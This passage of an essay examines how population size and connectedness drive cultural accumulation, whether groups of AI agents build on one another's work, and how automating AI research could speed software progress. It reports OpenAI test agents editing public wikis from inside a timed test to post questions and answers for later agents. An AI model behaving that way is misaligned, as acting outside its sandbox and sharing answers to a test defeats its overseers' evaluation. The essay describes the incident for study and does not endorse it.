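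Fay and colleagues suspect that four planes were too many to remember. Judges compared photographs of the planes and found that copies were less faithful when learners had seen more planes. Learners in larger groups also made planes with more folds, which may have been harder to copy. In Henrich's model, the extra teachers raised α. With β at 1, choosing among four teachers instead of one adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the gain from selective copying, so an increase of 1.39 in α would cancel the addition.

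In the 2013 and 2014 studies, participants could look at the scores and study only the best work, whereas Fay's participants had to look at every plane. A larger group therefore seems to help when learners can find the best example and ignore the rest, and it can do harm when they cannot.

### Partly connected groups

Contact between groups increases the number of people each person can learn from. A 2009 simulation by Adam Powell and colleagues found that more migration between groups had much the same effect on skill as a denser population. But contact can also remove the variety that learners select from. Henrich's formula leaves out this loss because it keeps the spread, β, constant.

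*The foundations of the human cultural niche* also reports that groups in its item-combining experiment made their most complex objects when information was easy to get and the population was large but only partly connected. In 2016 Derex and Robert Boyd followed up their experiment by comparing fully and partly connected groups of the same size. In the fully connected groups everyone copied the most successful members, and the variety of solutions collapsed. The partly connected groups kept more variety and reached complex solutions that none of the fully connected groups found.

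For example, suppose a new medicine requires combining the results of two lines of work that look equally promising at first. If 16 people all see one another's results, they may all join whichever line pulls ahead and abandon the other. If they instead work in four separate groups, and each group settles on one line at random, there is a 7 in 8 chance that both lines survive. The groups still have to share their results eventually, because the medicine requires both lines.

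The programming contests lost variety in the same way. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, a review of this research, likewise concludes that the size and connectedness of a society can increase or reduce innovation. The evidence doesn't identify one level of contact that is best for all problems. More contact helps most when a skill is hard to preserve, and some separation helps when people need to explore several approaches at once.

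### Twice the minds

Nearly everyone in this dispute could accept that a skill can require a minimum number of learners. The losses seen in small laboratory groups support this, and critics of the Tasmanian case mainly doubt that the threshold explains what happened there. The threshold's size, *N*\*, is much less certain because it rises exponentially with a ratio that researchers have hardly measured. Raising that ratio by one multiplies *N*\* by about 2.7.

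Beyond the threshold, the logarithm follows from an assumption about how luck is distributed. In a Gumbel distribution, each additional β of skill makes a very good result about 2.7 times as rare, so a population must grow by that factor to gain one more β. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) replaced the Gumbel distribution with a bell curve and found that the threshold remained. Very good results are rarer under a bell curve, so the gain from a larger population shrinks further. The best of 1,000 people is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9.

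A larger population would gain more if great successes were more common. If a result ten times as good were only a hundred times as rare, the best of *N* attempts would improve with the square root of *N*, and doubling the population would make the best attempt about 1.4 times as good. The Tongan weavers' skills fitted the Gumbel distribution, but scientific discoveries and inventions may be more unequal than weaving skills, as the large leaps in the programming contests suggest. The evidence for logarithmic gains is therefore stronger for traditional crafts than for research.

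*Investigation into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape through Evolutionary Logical Circuits* (Suyama and Sato, 2020) simulated a problem with no best solution, so improvement could continue indefinitely. Larger groups accumulated improvements faster, but the gain was smaller than expected, and each member contributed less as the group grew.

Modern cities provide the best evidence for a larger effect. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues reported in 2007 that patents and other measures of innovation rise with a city's population to the power of about 1.2, so a city twice as large produces about 2.3 times as many patents. Henrich and colleagues cite this research as support for the population effect, although *Explaining the Prevalence, Scaling and Variance of Urban Phenomena* (2016) notes that Henrich's model implies only a logarithmic gain. The two results are compatible because they describe different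 things. Inventors move to large cities, which raises those cities' patent counts without adding any inventors to the world, and a patent counts the same whether it improves a product slightly or greatly.

None of this evidence shows that doubling a whole population doubles its rate of progress, which Kremer's simplest model of long-run growth assumes. In Henrich's model, each doubling of the population adds the same 0.69β to the rate. Even the 25-fold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues cite for AI systems would add a constant 3.2β a year, so exponential growth in the number of learners would produce only a linear increase in the rate of progress.

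## Do groups of AI agents build on each other's work?

In Henrich's formula, a larger population gives each learner a better teacher to copy. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested whether larger groups of AI agents benefit in the same way.

A group of agents can succeed without any of them learning from the others, just as the larger groups in the fishing-net game kept the skill mainly because they had more members who might keep it. To demonstrate a ratchet among AIs, an experiment must therefore show that later agents start from what earlier agents found, that the group beats independent attempts that use the same amount of computing, and that the gains last, or grow as more agents join.

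### Attempts to build a ratchet

Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, tried to reproduce the whole cycle of human cultural accumulation in a system called POLIS, with four small language models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. Each model solves problems near the limit of its ability, and the system keeps a solution only if the other three models all accept it. The models rank the accepted solutions by qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared store. Once the store holds 1,024 solutions, every model trains on them, so one model's discovery changes the parameters of all four. The figures below are average scores on four tests, mostly of mathematics.

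| Model | Before training | Best method without a group | POLIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitCPM4-1B | 31.6 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 49.4 | 55.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 51.8 | 55.6 | 60.6 |

POLIS raised scores by 8.8 to 18.9 points, but it was only 2.9 to 6.5 points ahead of the best method for training a model by itself. The group also beat a control in which models learned in isolation. Neither comparison shows how well models could have done alone with the same amount of computing, because POLIS runs three checks on every solution and Zhuang does not report how much computing each method used. Scores rose steadily from round to round, but the group always had four members, so it is unknown whether a larger group would gain more.

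Checking the models' answers mattered most. When Zhuang removed this step, so that the models learned from one another's unchecked answers, their average score after training was 37.8 instead of 54.8, below their average of 41.5 before training.

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, simulates AI agents that can write notes but whose model parameters stay fixed. The simulation starts with 20 agents on a grid. They must find food, can produce offspring, and die after at most 100 time steps. Agents remember very little, so their knowledge outlives them mainly through notes that others can read and edit. Another language model then traced which notes drew on earlier ones.

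This study has a clear no-sharing control, in which agents could write notes but not see any. In the standard version, the longest line of descent among the notes averaged 175 links. In the control, the lines stayed short, which is almost guaranteed when agents can't read earlier notes. The control notes were also simpler, and each agent wrote 3.3 of them instead of 5.3. Agents in the standard version built on earlier notes, but their populations survived for only 1,671 steps on average, against 2,251 in the control, perhaps because the control agents had less to think about.

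Ideas can also build on one another for a long time without improving. In one run, some agents ordered everyone to report to a command hub, others replied with manifestos for independence, and then the orders reappeared.

The long lines also depended on a balance of conditions. Agents told to be creative wrote the most notes, 9.6 each, but neglected to eat and reproduce, and their populations died out after about 108 steps, barely one lifetime. When food was plentiful, a larger share of notes was highly original, but the longest lines averaged only 102 links and the agents fought more. Giving agents a memory of 20 steps instead of one cut the populations' survival by more than half.

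AI agents on EinsteinArena, a public website, have at least made measurable progress. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues launched the site in March 2026 with a set of open mathematical problems, and describe it in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026). Like entrants in the MathWorks programming contests, any agent can download the scoring program and the best solutions so far. Agents can also discuss their methods and failures in a forum. By May, they had set new records on 11 of the 15 problems.

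One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In eleven dimensions nobody knows, and AlphaEvolve held the record with 593. Agents on the site tried to fit 594 and scored each attempt by the total overlap. One agent found an arrangement with an overlap of 0.156. Several others spent a long time trying to improve it, with little success. Then another entrant submitted a very different arrangement with an overlap of 0.0119. Others refined that one, until an agent called KawaiiCorgi switched to a formula that was easier to minimize and brought the overlap close to zero. It noticed that many of the numbers describing the arrangement were almost whole, and by rounding them it obtained an exact solution. The researchers then had agents extend the result to 604 spheres.

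This is the clearest case of agents starting from one another's results, and the gains have lasted because each record stays public. But nobody ran the same agents without the forum and leaderboard for comparison. The agents' owners can stay anonymous, so nobody knows how much computing the records took. A separate system, SimpleTES, later beat the site's agents on one of the 11 problems, which suggests that sharing was not always necessary. The improvements also varied widely. One score rose from 0.921 to 0.995, while another changed only in the seventh decimal place.

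### What a successor inherits

Agents on EinsteinArena inherit complete solutions. In many other settings, an agent leaves only a short summary because its successor's context window has limited room. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much this hinders the successor in 56 small puzzle worlds with hidden rules. In one, a machine shuts down unless the player sets two dials to match some lamps and then presses the buttons in the right order. Every attempt starts from a different arrangement, so only the rules are worth passing on. The weakest model in the study reached the goal in 0.6 percent of attempts without help and in 95.8 percent when given the rules in 300 characters or fewer.

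In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters. The amount of play was the same, but all six models learned less in the chain. Knowledge did accumulate along the chain, but after eight lives the chain had got only about as far as the single agent had after four.

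The chain did as well as the single agent when each successor received the full record of earlier lives, so the change of agent did not cause the loss. The loss came mainly from agents summarizing summaries. When the writer of each note could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. One model's notes then contained 47 percent of a world's rules instead of 24 percent. Some rules become visible only after several lives, so an agent that has seen only one life and a short note can't work them out.

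Liu adapted the design from an experiment with people, in which chains of players who passed messages about unfamiliar games learned roughly as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. The games were different, so the comparison is rough, but current agents seem to write less useful notes than people do. Unlike people, an agent can make up for this by handing over everything it saw, but only while the record fits in its successor's context window. Each model lost the most knowledge in worlds at the edge of its own ability, which is where research takes place, so a stronger model still loses knowledge, but in harder worlds.

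Agents can inherit knowledge they could not have produced themselves when it is already in usable form. In *GlossoGen* (2026), strong models invented new languages while working together. Newcomers learned some of these languages, and the learners included weaker models that could not have constructed them alone.

### Many agents or one?

Few studies of AI teams match the effort given to the team and its baseline as carefully as Liu did. Many compare a team with a single answer from one model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies for this problem. In one of them, a debate among five agents was right 71.5 percent of the time, which was better than a single answer (67.0 percent on average) but worse than a majority vote among five separate answers (74.7 percent). Across the nine studies, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than repeated sampling or a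 single agent with a matched budget.

Conversation also uses a lot of computing. Suppose *K* agents each answer a question, read the other answers, and answer again. If an answer is as long as the question, the debate processes as much text as

2*K* + *K*(*K* − 1)/2

separate attempts. Five agents use as much as 20 attempts, and ten agents use as much as 65. The number of messages to read grows with the square of the group, so a large debate has to be much better than a small one just to justify its cost.

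In practice, a group of agents is hardly better than one. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) takes its name from a study of people pulling on a rope, published in 1913. If the effective size of a group of *N* members grows as *N*^*t*, the rope-pullers had a *t* of 0.55, so eight people pulled about as hard as three would have separately. For debating agents, *t* was 0.13 on a mathematics test and 0.01 on a test of general knowledge, so eight agents were equivalent to about 1.3 agents on the first test and hardly more than one on the second.

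Whether a team of AI agents does better than a single agent depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, holding tools, instructions and computing budgets equal. On financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 percent better than one agent. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 percent. Agents working independently also amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work.

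Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. A simple model in *PACE* suggests one reason. In each round of debate, a wrong agent has a 20 percent chance of switching to the right answer, and a right agent has a 10 percent chance of switching to a wrong one. If half the agents start out right, the share rises to 55 percent. If 80 percent start out right, it falls to 76 percent, because more agents have a right answer to abandon. A round of debate lowers the share whenever it starts above 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 67 percent. So as models improve, adding agents can start to hurt on tasks where it used to help.

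These studies are the best evidence on whether a group of agents outperforms a single agent given the same computing, and in most of them it doesn't. But they provide little evidence about accumulation, because most have agents discuss a question for a few rounds and then discard the discussion. The agents also usually receive the same information, so their messages cannot add any. Messages can add information when each agent holds different evidence, as scientists in different laboratories do, but the agents still have to use it well. In an experiment that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran with one open-weight model, debating agents with different pieces of the evidence scored below chance on four-option questions.

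### Copying without judging

In June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing shared work without any researcher arranging it. The tests were timed series of questions about public statistics, and some agents discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis from inside the test environment. Agents that had got further in a series posted the questions and their answers for those behind them. Each agent was active for an hour or two and remembered nothing afterward, so the work was preserved only on the wiki pages.

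De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analyzed 5,929 edits by 1,201 usernames. When agents chose where to write, what to call themselves and how to phrase things, they picked each option about as often as it appeared in what they could see. If a page had a fifth of the recent edits, about a fifth of newcomers who joined an existing page chose it. If two of the last ten names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers put "Scout" in their own. A simulation in which agents copy recent names, and invent a new piece of a name 7 percent of the time, closely matches the names the real agents chose, even though it doesn't model quality or prestige.

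In the Price equation, copying of this kind contributes nothing to average skill, because the number of learners who copy something does not depend on how good it is. It was still useful because it gave short-lived agents a common vocabulary and gathered them on a few pages where they could find help. It also made them easy to steer, since whoever wrote first set the habits of later agents.

The finding is narrower than the title suggests. One username is about as good as another, so agents had no reason to be choosy. A ratchet would need agents to copy right answers more often than wrong ones, and De Marzo and colleagues did not test whether they did.

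Cox and Adams (2026), in *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution*, show that selective copying can change which solution a group adopts. Their agents are single artificial neurons that can settle on either of two solutions, one easy to find and one harder but, by assumption, more useful. When 99 agents hold the easy solution, one holds the hard one, and all learn from one another equally, the lone agent gives up its solution. When agents learn more from teachers who are closer to the hard solution, the lone agent converts the other 99. However, the researchers built the measure of closeness into the model, and in most research nobody has such a measure until the work is done.

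Larger groups of agents can also be more certain to end up with a shared bias. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated populations in which random pairs of agents choose between two words and score points if they match. The agents' choices follow probabilities that the researchers measured in four language models. In small populations, early luck could lead the agents to settle on either word. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words, they settled on the same word in every run. This was sometimes the word that single agents had been less likely to choose. Between "her" and "his", populations based on two of the models settled on "her" and those based on the other two settled on "his", although single agents based on all four had nearly the same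 preferences.

Neither word is better than the other, so the experiment doesn't show that large groups make worse decisions. It does suggest that a hundred separate large populations of the same model could all reach the same conclusion, while a hundred small ones would reach different conclusions that someone could compare. In the human experiments, partly connected groups did well because they kept that kind of variety.

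### Variety and the pace of accumulation

Henrich worried that a population of AI systems might be too uniform to innovate, and his model can be used to make a rough estimate of the effect of uniformity. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) used the model in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* to study people who learn with the help of AI. They assume that AI makes a skill easier to copy, which lowers α, the typical shortfall from the teacher's skill, and makes people's results more alike, which lowers β, the spread. People use AI as a complement when they ask it for suggestions but do the work themselves, and as a substitute when they let it do most of the work. In the main comparison, a complement cuts α by 20 percent and β by 5 percent, while a substitute cuts both by half.

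The table applies those cuts to the skill from the last section (α = 7, β = 1), using Henrich's formula for the change in mean skill per generation.

| | α | β | Change with 1,000 learners | Change with 1 million learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7 | 1 | +0.48 | +7.39 |
| AI as a complement | 5.6 | 0.95 | +1.51 | +8.07 |
| AI as a substitute | 3.5 | 0.5 | +0.24 | +3.70 |

Light use of AI speeds up accumulation in this example, and heavy use halves its rate. Heavy use causes a far greater absolute loss in the larger population, because a large population's advantage comes from its exceptional results, and a smaller β makes those less exceptional. Zhong and colleagues also found that substitution slows accumulation more in larger populations.

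People would still have a reason to choose the substitute. When everyone copies the same best teacher, the average learner falls short of that teacher by α − 0.577β, which is 3.2 for substitute users and 5.1 for complement users. Substitute users therefore look more skilled in any given generation, and others imitate them. In the simulation, groups that used the substitute led at first, but groups that used the complement overtook them after 18 generations. When everyone could imitate anyone, the whole population ended up using the substitute. The complement prevailed only when people learned mostly within their own group, which gave slower but more inventive groups time to pull ahead.

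The size of each cut is an assumption, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that Henrich's original model also lacks strong quantitative support. Under the same formula, a population of nearly identical AI agents would copy accurately but vary little, so it could accumulate knowledge more slowly than expected for its size unless its designers added variety. The model also leaves out AI's own discoveries, which might offset the loss if people could learn from them.

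### When people keep what machines find

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can preserve machine discoveries and pass them on. Its 1,155 participants made ten moves through networks of points, with rewards from −50 to +400 per move. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the largest rewards, but people tend to avoid losses. Each population had five generations of eight players. From the second generation on, players saw the scores of five people from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and then recorded their own moves for the next generation.

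Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other fifteen, three of the first eight players were programs. The programs had practiced on 1,000 networks in five minutes, while people practiced on six in that time. Players knew that a teacher might be a machine, but not which teachers were machines.

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy. In the mixed populations, 90 percent of the second generation chose a machine as their teacher. Nine of the fifteen mixed populations still had players using the machines' strategy in the last generation, after the machines had gone, while the other six had learned it and then lost it. The mixed populations' average lead over the all-human ones shrank from about 405 points in the generation that learned directly from machines to about 229 three generations later. People in the experiment preserved a discovery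 with some losses, but they could not improve on it because it was already the best possible strategy.

Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to last among people. It must be hard enough that people would rarely find it themselves, easy enough for them to learn and pass on, and visibly better than what they already do. In their simulation, machines made no lasting difference when learners chose their teachers at random. In *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement of the *Nature Communications* study, Eisenmann argues that discoveries people can understand could give them new skills instead of making them more dependent on AI.

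People won't be able to understand many of the discoveries AI makes. Go players studied the unusual moves of DeepMind's AlphaGo and became better players. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, but biologists have not developed their own intuition from its results, so they still have to use the program.

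## What shape of AI growth the human record implies

In the growth equation, discoveries can support more people, who then make more discoveries. Among humans, this feedback weakened once families began having fewer children as they grew richer. AIs that do research could restore it, since better software lets the same chips run more of them.

### The growth equation for AI researchers

Let *A* stand for software efficiency, the useful work that AI systems get out of a unit of computing, and let *C* be the computing that a company uses to run AI researchers. The number of researchers is then proportional to *A* × *C*. Putting that in place of *N* in the growth equation gives

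growth rate of *A* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(λ+φ−1)

As before, λ describes how much extra researchers add, and φ describes how earlier discoveries affect later ones. If *C* is fixed, growth in *A* speeds up only when λ + φ is greater than 1. For φ below 1, economists usually write the same condition as

*r* = λ/(1 − φ) > 1

Here *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the effort makes software about 2.8 times as efficient, which supplies more than enough new researchers to double the effort again. If *r* is 0.8, efficiency rises only 1.7-fold, and each round supplies too few new researchers to double the effort again.

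The table compares two invented cases with a steady trend. In each, the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. φ is 0.5 in both invented cases. In the fast case, λ is 0.75, so each doubling takes 16 percent less time than the last. In the slow case, λ is 0.4, so each doubling takes 7 percent longer.

| Months needed | Fast case (*r* = 1.5) | Steady trend (*r* = 1) | Slow case (*r* = 0.8) |
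|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Fifth doubling | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| Tenth doubling | 2.5 | 12 | 22 |
| All ten together | 62 | 120 | 167 |

In the fast case, infinitely many doublings would take about 75 months in total, so every doubling after the tenth would have to fit into the last 13 months. After two years, though, efficiency would have grown only about 4.6-fold in the fast case, compared with 4-fold on the steady trend and 3.8-fold in the slow case. Measurements of software progress are too noisy to separate those three, so a takeoff of this kind could be well under way before the data showed it.

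### Estimates of *r*

Estimates of *r* outside AI vary widely. With λ at 1, the estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply an *r* of about 0.3 for the whole US economy and about 5 for computer chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Bloom's team measured research by spending, which covers equipment as well as people, so *r* for labor alone would be lower.

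Estimates for software are closer together. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds a new estimate to a list of earlier results.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Image recognition, first study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Image recognition, second study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
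| Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only one of their ranges excludes values below 1. A value just above 1 would also have little practical effect. If *r* were 1.07 and λ 0.75, each doubling would take only about 3 percent less time than the last, and if the first took 12 months, the series would take about 30 years to converge.

Chan and colleagues calculate a much faster case from a study of three kinds of AI research. Its averages are 1.40 for λ and about zero for φ, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as many discoveries, whereas economists normally assume λ cannot exceed 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ at 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up would take about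 23 months.

The choice of data matters even more. Tadepalli divides growth in efficiency by growth in research staff, which has been about 2.4-fold a year. One study found that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year, which by itself would put *r* near 1.4. Another found a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but attributed a factor of 2,700 to improvements whose benefit depends on the scale of computing. That leaves a factor of only 2.6, which would put *r* near 0.1. If past software progress relied so heavily on growing computing power, the historical record overstates what researchers could achieve with *C* fixed. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, which would raise *r*.

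### Many weak researchers or a few strong ones

The equation treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, a growing number of AI researchers wait for people to finish the remaining tasks. For example, if AI instantly does eight weeks of work on a ten-week project, the project still takes two weeks. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labor is spread more thinly over more tasks.

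Tadepalli estimates capability with a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The measure, called the *time horizon*, is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work left to people, so a human share of 50 percent would fall to 20 percent after one doubling and 8 percent after two.

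In the central estimate, capability growth scores 3.45, well above the threshold of 1 for acceleration, while efficiency scores 1.07, barely above it. Both exceeded the threshold in 49 percent of simulations that varied the inputs within their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments use.

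### Do experiments need more chips?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the shape of growth depends heavily on whether extra thinking can replace extra computing. If it can do so easily, the condition on *r* still applies. If it cannot, research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are, and growth accelerates only if φ is greater than 1. But if φ were greater than 1, a fixed number of human researchers would already have produced an explosion.

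Between these extremes, growth accelerates only if φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ (gamma) is the weight of computing in research. With the numbers from the fast case, γ must be less than a third.

According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. More efficient software would not help, because it would enlarge the training runs as much as the experiments. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way, since researchers can already predict some results of large models from very small ones.

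AI researchers could also choose their experiments better. In the programming contests, about 94 percent of entries failed to beat the leader, and a better forecaster would have skipped many of them. But if 5 percent of experiments succeed now, even an AI that always chose successful experiments would get only 20 times as many successes from the same chips. Further gains would need more chips or better ideas.

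*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) allows computing power to grow. It includes research on hardware and other technology, and the extra money a richer economy can spend on research. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite growth.

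The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti are more doubtful because, when some tasks still need people, each additional AI worker adds less and growth gradually slows. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important and that their simplest calculation leaves them out. They reply that AI can overcome the bottlenecks if it takes over new tasks quickly enough. Data on the speed of automation could test this claim.

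Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each feedback loop could sustain an acceleration: about 50 percent for software alone, 65 percent for better chip technology, and 80 percent for building more chips. The loops with the best odds are also the slowest, because new factories take years to build. An acceleration that depended on them would be more gradual than one from software alone.

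### How short can the loop get?

In the equation, every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that each round of improvement takes time, because someone has to design, train and deploy the better system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time* and proves that, however large the gains per round, growth cannot become infinite by any fixed date unless the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough.

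In the fast case above, the ninth doubling takes three months, and some training runs already take that long. After that, for the equation to hold, efficiency would have to double in less time than it takes to train a model. Developers could do this for a while by improving existing models without retraining them, or by making each new model more than twice as efficient. Ord doubts that they could shorten the loop indefinitely.

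Ord therefore thinks the following sequence is plausible. AI first improves at the steady exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. The rate rises as AI takes over the work, levels off much higher when the loop cannot get any shorter, and falls when improvements run out. Ord derives this sequence from the mechanics of AI development, but it resembles Hanson's reading of economic history, in which growth twice shifted from one steady rate to a much faster one.

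Growth can also keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. Suppose φ is 1 and discoveries rise only with the logarithm of the number of learners, as improvement in a craft does in Henrich's model. The growth rate of *A* then rises with the logarithm of *A*. Ord shows that *A* then grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. If φ is even slightly below 1, the logarithmic gains from adding learners are too weak to sustain an acceleration. The human evidence on population size, if it applies to research, therefore favors a slower rise than the fast case.

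### Replacing human conditions with AI ones

Five differences between people and AI systems would change the shape of growth, and they do not all push the same way.

AI models can be copied without teaching each copy, which makes growth faster, and more abrupt if AI reaches expert level in most research tasks at about the same time. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, each day. Models in one research benchmark produced about 500,000 tokens on a task lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could run about 20 million AI researchers, though Chan and colleagues say the estimate could be about ten times too high or too low. Many of those chips now serve customers, but even 2 million researchers would far exceed the thousands of people that AI companies employ.

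If a company went from 5,000 researchers to 2 million equally good ones, software progress would, by the growth equation, become 89 times as fast with a λ of 0.75 and 11 times as fast with the slow case's λ of 0.4. In the slow case growth would then fade, but efficiency would have to double about 35 times before progress returned to its original rate. Growth with an *r* below 1 therefore can't keep accelerating, but it can still include a large burst. A shortage of chips for experiments would shrink the burst, and automation that arrived one task at a time would spread it over years.

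AI systems do not die, which makes growth faster and smoother. Career length limits their learning much less than it limits people's, and backups should prevent most of the losses of knowledge that set small human populations back. These advantages are incomplete as long as agents forget what they worked out in earlier sessions and pass on only short notes.

Because the copies are similar, they tend to succeed or fail together, which makes growth more irregular. They also duplicate each other's work, which lowers λ and makes growth slower than you would expect from their number. The fast and slow cases differ only in λ, so the variety among AI researchers could determine whether growth speeds up or fades.

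When computing power sets the size of the population, growth becomes faster. It also usually becomes smoother, because the number of AI researchers follows trends in chips and software. But companies can also move chips between uses. A company that raised the share of its computing devoted to AI researchers from 10 percent to 50 percent would have five times as many within days, and outsiders might not find out.

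Learners that can redesign themselves have no counterpart in human history. This ability makes growth faster because each design improvement raises the output of every copy. How abrupt the change would be depends on *r* and on the generation time, so a series of modest redesigns could still look smooth, while a new learning algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects would look abrupt.

### Research speed in 2026

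AI agents now do enough research for companies to measure their contribution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate doubled in seven months, but it can double only once more because it cannot exceed 100 percent. If the odds of success grow by the same factor over the next seven months, the rate will reach about 71 percent. These two measurements cannot show whether progress is speeding up, because that takes at least three.

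Performance on individual tasks varies widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Better inference code is one of the main ways to run more AI researchers on the same chips, so agents are still weak at work that matters most to the feedback loop.

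OpenAI's September report was similarly mixed. According to The Rundown AI, a newsletter, more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours needed human intervention. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had more computing power, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents.

Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed under only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that AI cannot yet develop its own successor autonomously and that this outcome is not inevitable.

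All of these figures describe what goes into research. In a July note, METR (2026) distinguishes them from an acceleration in what AI systems can do, which is the evidence that matters for takeoff. Time horizons have lengthened faster since 2023, but that change began when AI wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code, so feedback from AI research probably did not cause it. Ord warns that a time horizon could become infinite if a model stopped making mistakes on a narrow range of tasks. In a second note, METR (2026) concludes that an extended and rapid acceleration is possible, but that its estimates of the feedback are very loose.

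In other sciences, the bottleneck may come later, when ideas are tested. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. If a laboratory can test 50 ideas a year and AI raises its supply of ideas from 60 to 120 a year, it still tests 50, and its backlog grows by 70 a year instead of 10. AI research should be less constrained because agents can run many of its tests.

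### What each view predicts

Any forecast for the next few years assumes that companies will keep trying to speed up AI development, which may not hold. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. If companies chose to slow down, that would not be evidence against any of the three views.

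If culture explains the human leap and AI need not repeat it, agents should take over research one kind of task at a time, and each new model's abilities should be roughly predictable from earlier and smaller models. Progress may still speed up over several generations of models. The rise from 23 to 46 percent and the uneven performance across tasks both fit this view. A single change in training that added several years of progress in many fields at once, without a matching increase in computing power, would be strong evidence against it.

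People who expect AI to repeat the leap should also expect progress to stay near its trend until AI gains a missing ability, and then rise sharply. Memory is the most testable candidate for that ability. This version of the view would be wrong if companies found a reliable way to turn each day's discoveries into lasting changes in a model, and the model's research ability then stayed on trend for a year or more. Byrnes's version would be wrong if language models automated most AI research without a new learning algorithm. The absence of a jump alone is weak evidence against the view, because its defenders can always say that the missing ability has not arrived. Naming the ability in advance would make the view easier to test.

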